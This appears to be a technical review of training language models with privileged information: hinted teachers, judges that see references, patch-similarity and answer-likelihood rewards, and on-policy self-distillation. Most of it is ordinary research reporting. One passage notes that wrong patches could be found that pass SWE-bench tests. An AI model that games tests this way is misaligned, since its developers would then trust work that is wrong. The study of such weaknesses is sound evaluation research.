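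The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded the model for completing the task, and an agent that lacks a detail can often call a tool to find it. A list of tool names without the details still leaves the agent to look them up. More importantly, counting words can't detect the habit in the two-door example, because a model doesn't need to mention a hint to open a door without looking.

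Success on new tasks is a better test, and training on text written with hints did well by that measure. Qwen3-8B completed 23.9% of unseen retail tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 31.1% after training on the teacher's hinted runs, with both successes and failures scored. The benefit was usually smaller when the hint changed the model's behaviour more. The hint that listed only tool names changed behaviour least and, for this kind of training, gave the best results on the customer-service tasks.

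Penaloza and colleagues also tried filtering by outcome. They trained a teacher to use the hints, then fine-tuned the student only on the teacher's successful runs. The student did better than one fine-tuned on the stronger model's actions, but worse than one fine-tuned on that model's actions and reasoning together. When they replaced the filter with reinforcement learning that also used the failed runs, the student outperformed both. A hinted writer's failed runs therefore contain useful information that an outcome filter discards, although the writer had the hint in those runs too.

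### What follows for answer-conditioned mathematics

None of these experiments trained a model on mathematical solutions written with the answer in view and filtered for correctness, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Unlike the two-door example, a mathematics question contains everything needed to find the answer, and a full derivation shows the reader how to get there. If a model fails only because it slips in a familiar method, seeing the answer may help it write out the method correctly, and the resulting text need not depend on the hint. STaR's gains on commonsense questions confirm that training on hinted reasoning can help a model answer without the hint.

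The danger is greatest when the hard part of a problem is the search. A writer who knows the answer can choose the right substitution, divisor or case on the first try and leave out the failed attempts that would otherwise have come before it. Neither an answer check nor the step checks that Zhang added would reject the short solution to 8,051, because it contains no error. The hint may also remove expressions of doubt that prompt a model to reconsider. Liao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they deleted the hint before training, which is consistent with this kind of harm.

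The form of the hint may matter as much as the filter. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a strong model taught a weaker one using different kinds of privileged information. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone. In self-distillation, the final answer alone had little effect.

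A developer can look for the hidden habit by testing the trained model without hints on new problems that require search, and comparing it with a model trained on the same number of correct solutions that it produced without help. Training on the new attempts that pass a check can then favour useful search again, if the model still searches often enough for some of them to include it.

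## What changes when only the judge sees the reference?

A developer can have the model write its responses without the reference and show the reference only to the judge that ranks them. This avoids the habits of a writer who has seen the reference. In the two-door example, the preference pairs then favour looking first, provided the judge checks only whether each response wins.

This works because the judge scores outcomes. Suppose instead that the reference is a text that picks the correct door without looking, and the judge scores how closely each response resembles it. A lucky guess then ranks first, looking before choosing ranks second, and an unlucky guess ranks last. If the developer pairs the best response with the worst, looking never appears in a pair, and the preferences for the left and right doors cancel out over many games. A reference can therefore distort what a model learns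 even if only the judge reads it.

### A model that judges its own responses

Shi and colleagues first measured how much a reference helps a judge. Eleven open models judged pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had picked the better response. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one.

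The judges also needed instructions on how to use the reference. With an older prompt that gave little guidance, accuracy was 74.0% when GPT-4o wrote the reference and 73.3% when each judge wrote its own. Weak judges benefited most from the better prompt and reference together. Mistral-Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B lost about a percentage point.

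The researchers then used the method to train two smaller models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, on 60,000 general instructions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference response to each instruction, for about $40 in total. After supervised fine-tuning on these references, each model wrote five responses per instruction and judged all ten pairs using the reference. The responses with the best and worst average results formed the pair for DPO. In a comparison run, the model judged its responses without the reference.

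| Score after each stage | Llama-3, AlpacaEval | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

DPO with the reference-guided judge scored 16.5 to 21.2 points higher than fine-tuning alone. Without a reference, the judge still produced 70% to 87% of that gain, and the reference added the remaining 2.3 to 5.6 points. The 2.3-point difference, for Qwen2.5 on Arena-Hard, is about as large as the uncertainty Shi and colleagues report for each score.

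Even the judge that saw no reference had learned from the references, because it was the same model that had just trained on DeepSeek-V3's responses to these instructions. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of showing the judge the reference, not the full benefit of having references. Shi and colleagues call the setting "semi-self-improvement".

Who writes the references could matter more than whether the judge sees them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, Llama-3's final AlpacaEval score was 44.4 rather than 73.1. Letting the judge see these weaker references added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, where the stronger references had added much less. This supports the claim that the method doesn't need a frontier model's references, but how much it helps seems hard to predict.

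### Ranking the turns of a conversation

When an agent works over several turns, a judgement of the final result doesn't show which turns helped. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model to score individual turns and let it read the reference solution. They tested it on ColBench, a benchmark they built for agents that work with a user. In its programming tasks, the agent receives a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated user about missing details. It succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests.

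The critic learned from 15,000 recorded conversations. The researchers paired conversations about the same task and marked the one with the better outcome as preferred. The critic's score for a turn $a_t$ of $L$ tokens, given the conversation so far $o_t$ and the reference $c$, is

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}.$$

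This is the log-ratio from DPO, averaged over tokens and with the reference solution in the prompt. Training adds up the scores in each conversation and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the totals:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big),$$

where plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected conversations. The labels cover only whole conversations, so the critic has to work out for itself which turns made the difference. If successful conversations more often include a question about how to handle empty input, for example, such questions come to score higher.

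To train the agent, the researchers sampled 16 candidate turns at each point in a conversation. The agent saw only the conversation, while the critic also saw the reference. They took a random turn from the critic's top eight as the preferred response and one from the bottom eight as the rejected response, then applied DPO. This stage needed no new conversations with the user.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Tests passed (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
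|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 40.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 48.0 | 34.4 |
| DPO on turns, critic without the reference | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| DPO on turns, critic with the reference | 56.8 | 40.4 |

The full method solved 40.4% of the tasks, the same as GPT-4o and 6 points more than DPO on whole conversations. Training with a critic that couldn't see the reference worked worse than training without a critic. When the critic read the reference but predicted its score as a plain number, the agent solved 36.2%. Removing the division by $L$ cut success to 3.6% because the agent's responses became shorter and shorter. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge that saw the reference gave limited help in choosing between turns and was easily distracted by length and formatting.

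The ablation removes the reference only from the critic, so every run in the table still learned from the reference in some form. The simulated user reads the reference code and answers the agent's questions from it, both in the recorded conversations and at test time. The reference also affects what counts as success, because the developers kept only tasks whose reference code passed the hidden tests. In ColBench's other half, where the agent designs a web page, the reward is the page's visual similarity to the reference page.

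This may explain why the reference mattered so much more here than in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A capable judge can often work out a good answer to a general question, but it can't deduce a user's unstated wishes from a short description. The agent can't deduce them either, but it can ask the user. The arrangement therefore meets Robert and Qader's criterion that the student should be able to recover the privileged information when working alone.

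### A verifier that learns to work without the solution

A judge can also explain what is wrong with a response. In a verification–refinement loop, a generator writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or gives feedback, and the generator uses any feedback to revise it. An untrained verifier often accepts plausible but wrong solutions or gives vague feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) relies on a model's ability, when shown the reference solution, to often find errors it would otherwise miss.

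They train the verifier by on-policy self-distillation, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The teacher $V^{\star}$ reads the problem $x$, an attempt $y$ and the reference solution $s$, while the student $V_\theta$ reads only the problem and the attempt. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^{\star}(\cdot\mid x,y,s)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}},$$

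where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions over verdicts and feedback. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the student for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt.

Using the trained verifier at test time raised accuracy substantially. On hard mathematics problems, which Qwen3-8B had solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, accuracy after refinement was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%. The largest gain was on science questions that the model had also never solved. It answered 1.5% of them correctly without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. Part of the gain in mathematics came from better feedback rather than better verdicts. When the researchers supplied true verdicts and varied only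 the feedback, accuracy on the hard problems was 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained one's.

Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and trained the generator inside the loop, rewarding it when its final revision was correct. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and more of the same reinforcement learning produced no gain. Training inside the loop raised the generator's accuracy with no verifier at test time from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

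Little of this improvement required reference solutions, as a comparison with another run shows. In that run, the generator gave itself feedback, and no model in the pipeline had access to a reference solution. The table pools the hard and hardest problems.

| Further training of the generator | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds of feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Inside the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
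| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Inside the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The generator's first attempts improved by 7.5 points when it trained with the solution-trained verifier and by 6.1 points when it trained with its own feedback. Wu and Raghunathan conclude on their project page that the loop itself drives most of the improvement from training. The verifier helped more when it was present at test time, adding 3.9 points to the result after 20 rounds. The self-feedback run, which had no solutions, still used reference answers because its reward depended on whether the final revision was correct.

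### Similarity to a reference patch

A formula can compare a response with the reference using less compute than a model needs, but it may measure the wrong thing. When Shi and colleagues ranked responses by ROUGE, which counts words and word pairs shared with the reference, Llama-3's AlpacaEval score rose only from 53.9 to 56.4. It rose to 67.5 when the model judged the responses itself without a reference.

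Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used textual similarity to train Llama-3.3-70B to fix software bugs. They gathered bug reports from GitHub along with the patches (sets of code changes) that developers had accepted. The model read a report and the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote its own patch. A badly formatted response earned a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward was the similarity between the two patches, from 0 to 1, according to Python's standard tool for comparing sequences:

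$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the total number in both texts.

Running each project's tests would have checked what the code does, but it takes a lot of compute, and many projects lack a ready environment for running them. Measuring similarity requires only the accepted patch, so almost any bug fix on GitHub can serve as training data.

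The method worked despite its crude reward. Given the right files and one attempt per bug, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic solutions built from the same kind of data reached 29.6%. The starting model fixed 5.4%, but only 12.2% of its responses had the right format, so much of the trained model's improvement over it probably came from better formatting. The full system reached 41.0%, but it generated 500 patches per bug and used tests to choose among them. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. That reward stayed near zero throughout training because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly.

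A similarity reward can score a wrong patch higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference contains the line `if count > 0:` and `count` is always a whole number. The line `if count >= 1:` does the same thing, while `if count < 0:` reverses the condition. Comparing each line with the reference character by character gives 0.89 for the correct alternative and 0.92 for the wrong one. A correct fix in a different part of the program could score far lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

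Later work confirms that textual similarity is a weak guide. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model's estimate of whether two patches mean the same thing led to better bug fixing than textual similarity did. Textual similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable, while the language model's estimate remained informative even when the code looked different. *Satori-SWE* (2025) likewise found a trained reward model more effective than string matching, although the reward model led to more syntax errors. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

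Other developers have returned to running the code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, which rewards only verified completion of the task, and Qwen3-Coder, which trains across 20,000 parallel environments. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing every test the standard recipe for software agents. Such a reward gives no credit for a partly correct patch. Rewarding the share of tests passed can also mislead, because a hundred trivial tests may outweigh one difficult test, and the code may have passed many of the tests before the patch. CodeLift therefore groups tests that the same patches fail and gives more weight to the groups that fewer patches pass.

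Tests can also accept a wrong patch. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests. None of these studies trained the same model on the same bugs twice, once using similarity and once using tests, so it remains unclear how much is lost by relying on similarity.

### The model's own probability of the answer

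The model being trained can also score its own reasoning. It writes the reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, and the developer then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and reads off how probable the model finds it. If the reasoning points clearly to 624 pages, the model should assign "624" a high probability. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree. It equals the average result of an exact-match check on the answers $y$ that the model might have written:

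$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

Computing the average reward directly makes the training signal less noisy, because the reward no longer depends on which answer the model happens to sample. Reasoning that would lead to the right answer 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.3 every time, instead of 1 on some attempts and 0 on others.

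The reference does more than score the response, however. The update for one piece of reasoning is

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets makes useful reasoning more likely. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, and the factor in front gives it little weight when the reasoning doesn't support that answer. VeriFree therefore trains the model on reasoning it generated itself, followed by the reference answer.

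The equivalence with answer checking holds only if there is one correct way to write the answer. Suppose the reference is 8/5. One piece of sound reasoning leads the model to write "1.6" 90% of the time and "8/5" 5% of the time. Another piece of reasoning ends in a guess that is "8/5" 30% of the time and wrong otherwise. The sound reasoning scores 0.05 and the guess scores 0.30, whereas a checker that recognised equivalent numbers would give them 0.95 and 0.30.

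Zhou, Liu and colleagues limited the problem by training only on answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B scored 67.2% when trained with VeriFree and 65.9% when trained on the verdicts of a separate verifier model. The smaller models scored about the same under both methods. Answers to multiple-choice questions vary little in wording, so these scores are weak evidence of how VeriFree handles paraphrases. In a separate experiment on mathematics, adding equivalent forms of each reference answer improved results slightly.

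Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tried to make the reward less sensitive to wording. They average the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, then subtract the same average computed without any reasoning:

$$\hat r=\text{clip}\Big(0,1,\;\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})-r'\Big).$$

Here $r'$ is the score without reasoning, and clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1%, 70% and 90% to the three tokens of a reference answer. Raising the first to 5% multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. An unexpected synonym in the reference therefore lowers the average proportionally much less than the product.

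Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems. It scored 55.4% after training with the average and 33.5% after training with the likelihood of the whole answer. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR's mean score was 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 49.4% for Yu and colleagues' own run of VeriFree.

Averaging reduces the penalty for an unfamiliar form but doesn't remove it. In the 8/5 example, suppose only the first token is uncertain, and the other two are certain given the first. Before the subtraction, the sound reasoning scores 0.68 and the guess 0.77, so the guess still ranks higher. Predictable words in the reference also raise the average, although subtracting $r'$ removes some of this effect. *DARL* (2026) builds on this kind of reward and aims to encourage more diverse answers.

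Long references create a further difficulty. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several of these rewards on two small models. On mathematics questions with short answers, they all worked about as well as ordinary answer checking when the model always chose its most likely token. The results for Llama-3.2-3B on long mathematical proofs were very different:

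| Training | Average log-probability per token of the reference | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| Probability of the whole reference (VeriFree) | −1.286 | 470 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability of the whole reference | −1.112 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference | −1.113 | 5 |

The model learned almost nothing from the probability reward. At the starting average log-probability of −1.287 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 1 in $10^{112}$, so every attempt gets a reward near zero. Taking the logarithm keeps the reward usable, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes log-probabilities as more practical for long references.

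The logarithm also changes how much weight the reference gets in training. VeriFree's update gives the supervised term little weight when the reasoning is poor. With a log-probability reward, the weight is always 1, so the model learns to produce the reference regardless of its reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues give an example in which the model's reasoning leads to 7 apples but the correct answer is 6. Training would still push the model to write 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning.

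In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment, the model almost stopped reasoning. Early in training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher probability for the reference, so the reward favoured brevity. Once the reasoning was gone, the method amounted to supervised fine-tuning on the reference and gave nearly identical results. Penalising short reasoning kept the reasoning from shrinking but made performance worse. They note that an earlier study, which used a related reward and trained for about ten times as long, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

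## Does a teacher that sees the solution pass the solution on?

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with the reference solution in its prompt, supplies a target for every token of that attempt. This seems to offer the benefits of a solution without making the model copy one. Every attempt yields a training signal, even on problems the model never solves, where answer checking and GRPO provide none. Accuracy often rises, but in the second half of 2026, several groups repeated the training without the solution, or with the solution to a different problem, and accuracy often rose just as much.

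### One training step

Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in January 2026 with Qwen3 models. The student writes one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, and the teacher's prompt tells it to understand the reference solution and then solve the problem its own way. If $q_n(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $n$, and $p_n(v)$ is the student's, the loss for an attempt of $T$ tokens is

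$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\min\Big(q_n(v)\log\frac{q_n(v)}{p_n(v)},\;\tau\Big).$$

Without the cap $\tau$, the inner sum would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree. Zhao and colleagues added the cap because the models disagreed most on stylistic words, such as reasoning connectives, and these disagreements outweighed the ones about mathematics. The teacher keeps the model's weights from before training, which made training more stable.

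A variant that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, and raises or lowers that token's probability according to $\log q_n - \log p_n$. With Qwen3-4B, this variant's pass@8 was 2 to 3 points lower on two competitions.

The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, three school mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
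|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the solutions lowered accuracy for all three models, apparently because the solutions were concise and taught the models to reason more briefly. Self-distillation used the same solutions without lowering accuracy. Its lead over GRPO is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test score for each competition. After a fixed 100 steps of self-distillation, the two larger models were 1.3 and 0.6 points behind GRPO's best scores. Only the smallest model had a clear lead.

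The reduction in computation is much larger. GRPO sampled eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no variation in reward, so the model learned nothing from them. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran both methods for 50 steps on the same mathematics problems. With Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. With Qwen3-8B, however, self-distillation ended at 60.8%, below both GRPO (63.4%) and the untrained model (64.1%).

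### The teacher's other advantage

Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode" that can be switched on or off in the prompt. With thinking on, the model first writes a long passage of reasoning, in which it often questions its work and starts over, and then answers. With thinking off, it answers directly, though it may still show its steps. Both modes use the same weights, but on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B without further training scores about 76% with thinking on and 28% with thinking off.

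Zhao and colleagues got their best results by turning thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. The teacher also had the solution, so a gain over the starting model could come from either advantage. Li and colleagues separated the two by removing only the solution. Average accuracy across three sizes of Qwen3, tested with thinking on, rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% when it had only the problem.

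*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase et al., August 2026) tested a wider range of prompts. In the main condition, the teacher received a worked solution to a different problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. The table gives averages over the same three competitions. Thinking was on for the teacher and the test in the 1.7B runs, and off throughout in the others.

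| Addition to the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 36.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| The right solution | 40.5 | 23.1 | 31.1 |
| A different problem and its solution | 41.2 | 26.1 | 41.4 |
| Nothing | 41.0 | 0.8 | – |
| The final answer only | 39.4 | 15.3 | – |
| A physics problem and its solution | – | 15.9 | – |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | – | 4.3 | – |

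Students still learned when the teacher wasn't given the solutions to their problems. The 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 55.8% when the teacher was given solutions to different problems, and to 45.0% when it was given solutions to the same problems. The 4B model averaged 28.5% when the teacher was given one fixed algebra problem throughout training, and 29.6% when that example contained an error that changed the final answer.

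But arbitrary text did not work. With physics examples, the 4B model scored lower than before training, and many of its responses repeated endlessly. With the 1 + 1 example, its responses grew to an average of about 19,000 tokens, nearly three times as long as with ordinary mathematics examples. Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so small differences between rows mean little.

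The strangest result is the 4B model's collapse to 0.8% when the teacher had only the problem. In that run the teacher and student had the same starting weights, mode and information, so they should have agreed almost perfectly and the training should have changed almost nothing. The likely cause is the cap in the loss, which Ichihara and colleagues set to 0.05 for the 1.7B model, but to $10^{-6}$ for the 4B model and $10^{-7}$ for the 8B model.

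### A loss that moves the student away from its teacher

In November, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, worked out what such a small cap does. Once a token's term reaches the cap, it becomes a constant and stops pulling on the student. With a tiny cap, this happens to nearly every token that the teacher favours more than the student does. The terms that still pull belong to the tokens that the teacher favours less. He and colleagues prove that the resulting update is the same as ordinary distillation towards a different target,

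$$r(v) = \begin{cases} Q\,p(v) & \text{if the term for } v \text{ is capped},\\ q(v) + Q\,p(v) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is the teacher's total probability for the capped tokens.

Suppose the student is equally likely to continue with "so" or "wait", and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives "so" 70% and "wait" 30%. The term for "so" is $0.7\log(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.24, so the cap applies and $Q$ is 0.7. The target for "so" is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, which leaves 65% for "wait". The student therefore learns to express more doubt, even though the teacher gave "wait" a lower probability than the student did.

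A cap of 0.05 has the same effect in this example, but it doesn't affect milder disagreements. If the teacher gives "so" 52%, the term is only 0.02, and the student moves towards the teacher as intended. With a cap of $10^{-7}$, the target for "wait" becomes 74%. The push away from the teacher doesn't fade as the two models' predictions converge, which would explain the 4B collapse. Slight differences between teacher and student, from rounding or the wording of their prompts, would be enough to trigger it.

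He and colleagues confirmed the reversal in training, with thinking turned off throughout. Without a cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved towards its teacher. Its responses shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a cap of $10^{-7}$, Qwen3-8B moved away from its teacher. Its responses grew from about 5,800 tokens to 13,200, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

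They then reversed the direction on purpose, with a target proportional to $p^{n+1}/q^{n}$, where $n$ sets the strength of the reversal. The three models' best scores on AIME 2024 rose from about 14%, 23% and 27% to 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%, and their responses became roughly four to six times as long. At the strongest setting, $n=1$, solutions to different problems led to higher scores than the right ones. Training this way has to stop in time, because by step 60 of the $n=1$ run with the right solutions, every response hit the limit of 32,000 tokens and accuracy was zero.

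He et al. conclude that privileged teachers are "thinking switches", which control how much a student thinks and not what it knows. This explains their own runs well. With thinking off, the trained 8B model scores 73.8%, close to the untrained model's 76% with thinking on, so training mostly restored an ability the model already had in its other mode. But response length alone can't explain the improvement. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, the reversed loss also made Qwen3-1.7B's responses much longer, but its best score was 16.3%.

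Because of the reversal, Ichihara and colleagues' scores of 55.8% and 45.0% for the 8B model don't show that a teacher is better to imitate when it sees a solution to the wrong problem. The loss that produced them mostly pushed the student away from its teacher. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern with a cap of $10^{-7}$ and thinking off. On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B rose from an average of 35.6% to 59.5% with the right solutions and to 67.6% with solutions to different problems. When they turned on the teacher's thinking and used a cap of 0.06, the averages were 59.4% with the right solutions and 60.3% with none. The conclusion that the solution was unnecessary therefore still holds with the larger cap, but it hasn't been shown that a wrong solution keeps its advantage there.

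### A better solver but not a better marker

Imitating a teacher helps only if the teacher's probabilities point the student in a useful direction. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, October 2026) tests whether they do, using three sizes of Qwen3, a cap of 0.05 and, in most comparisons, three training runs per condition.

The teacher solved far more problems when it saw the solution. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 screening attempts, it solved 0% to 3% from the problem alone and 41% to 64% with the solution, depending on model size. When it continued a student's attempt from just after a mistake, it reached a valid solution 75% to 89% of the time if it had seen the solution and 49% to 66% if it had not.

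Seeing the solution did not make the teacher better at marking attempts. When asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. For pairs of partial attempts, one cut off before the error and one after it, it judged both correctly at most 13% of the time. A teacher can evidently repair an attempt by solving the problem again from the solution, without finding the mistake.

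Self-distillation uses the teacher's probabilities rather than a written verdict, so Qiu and Agarwal also examined those probabilities. If the teacher's targets reflected correctness, the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities should be wider on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the size of the gap distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance.

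They then trained students with thinking off, using teachers with thinking on. After 100 steps, in tests with thinking off, students whose teachers had only the problem scored higher than those whose teachers had the solution. The differences were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and only the 1.4-point difference could be noise. The solution helped early on, giving students a lead of 1.0 to 1.9 points after 20 steps. In tests with thinking on, the differences were small and mixed.

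Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the model's thinking mode improves its direct answers and the solution matters little. When the teacher, the student and the test all used the same mode, the standard method gave no lasting gain. This explanation fits the largest improvements, which occurred where the two modes were furthest apart, but they leave the mechanism open. Training may make thinking-mode behaviour easier to bring out when thinking is off.

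The transfer is incomplete. Qiu and Agarwal trained models for 16 epochs on a few dozen problems that the models had failed on all 16 attempts with thinking off. After training, the models solved these problems on only 3% to 7% of attempts with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with thinking on.

### What the right solution adds

The solution may still contribute something. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its contribution directly in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote or extracted six kinds of reference, all ending in the same correct answer. They compared training with each kind to otherwise identical training in which the teacher had no reference. The teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, as in the original method, and the cap was 0.05. The gains below are for Qwen3-1.7B after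 100 steps, on 384 held-out problems with thinking on.

| Reference in the teacher's prompt | Average length (tokens) | Gain over the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
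| Complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. It is also the best of the six results, so the true contribution is probably smaller.

The evidence is somewhat clearer for SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family. After 50 steps, it scored 2.0 points higher when trained with the complete trace than without a reference. By step 100, it had fallen below its starting score with or without a reference, though it fell less with the trace.

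Zhang and colleagues also replaced the right reference with one of the same length from a different problem. This lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by about 2 points for both kinds of reference they tried, with one training run each. Li and colleagues used the same cap and gave the teacher and student the same mode, so the teacher's only advantage was its prompt. Across five models, scores with 256-token attempts rose 0.9 points with the right solution and fell 0.7 with an unrelated one. With 1,024-token attempts, scores fell 1.0 point with either solution.

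A final answer alone did worse in the same experiment, with losses of 3.7 and 5.0 points. In a separate test, whether the answer was correct made little difference. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong ones.

Showing the teacher the correct solution can matter more for smaller models. Shrestha and Tessier found that, with a thinking teacher and the NuminaMath problems, it improved the 4B model's results on all three competitions and the 1.7B model's on two, compared with showing no solution. With science problems, it didn't help the 4B model, and the 1.7B model did better without it on all three science tests.

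The strongest evidence that the teacher passes the solution on comes from a variant called Purified OPSD. A teacher with the solution in its prompt gives some tokens high probability only because they appear in the solution, which doesn't help a student without the solution. The variant estimates this effect using a copy of the model given only the solution, discounts the effect in the training target, and keeps the target close to what the model predicts from the problem alone.

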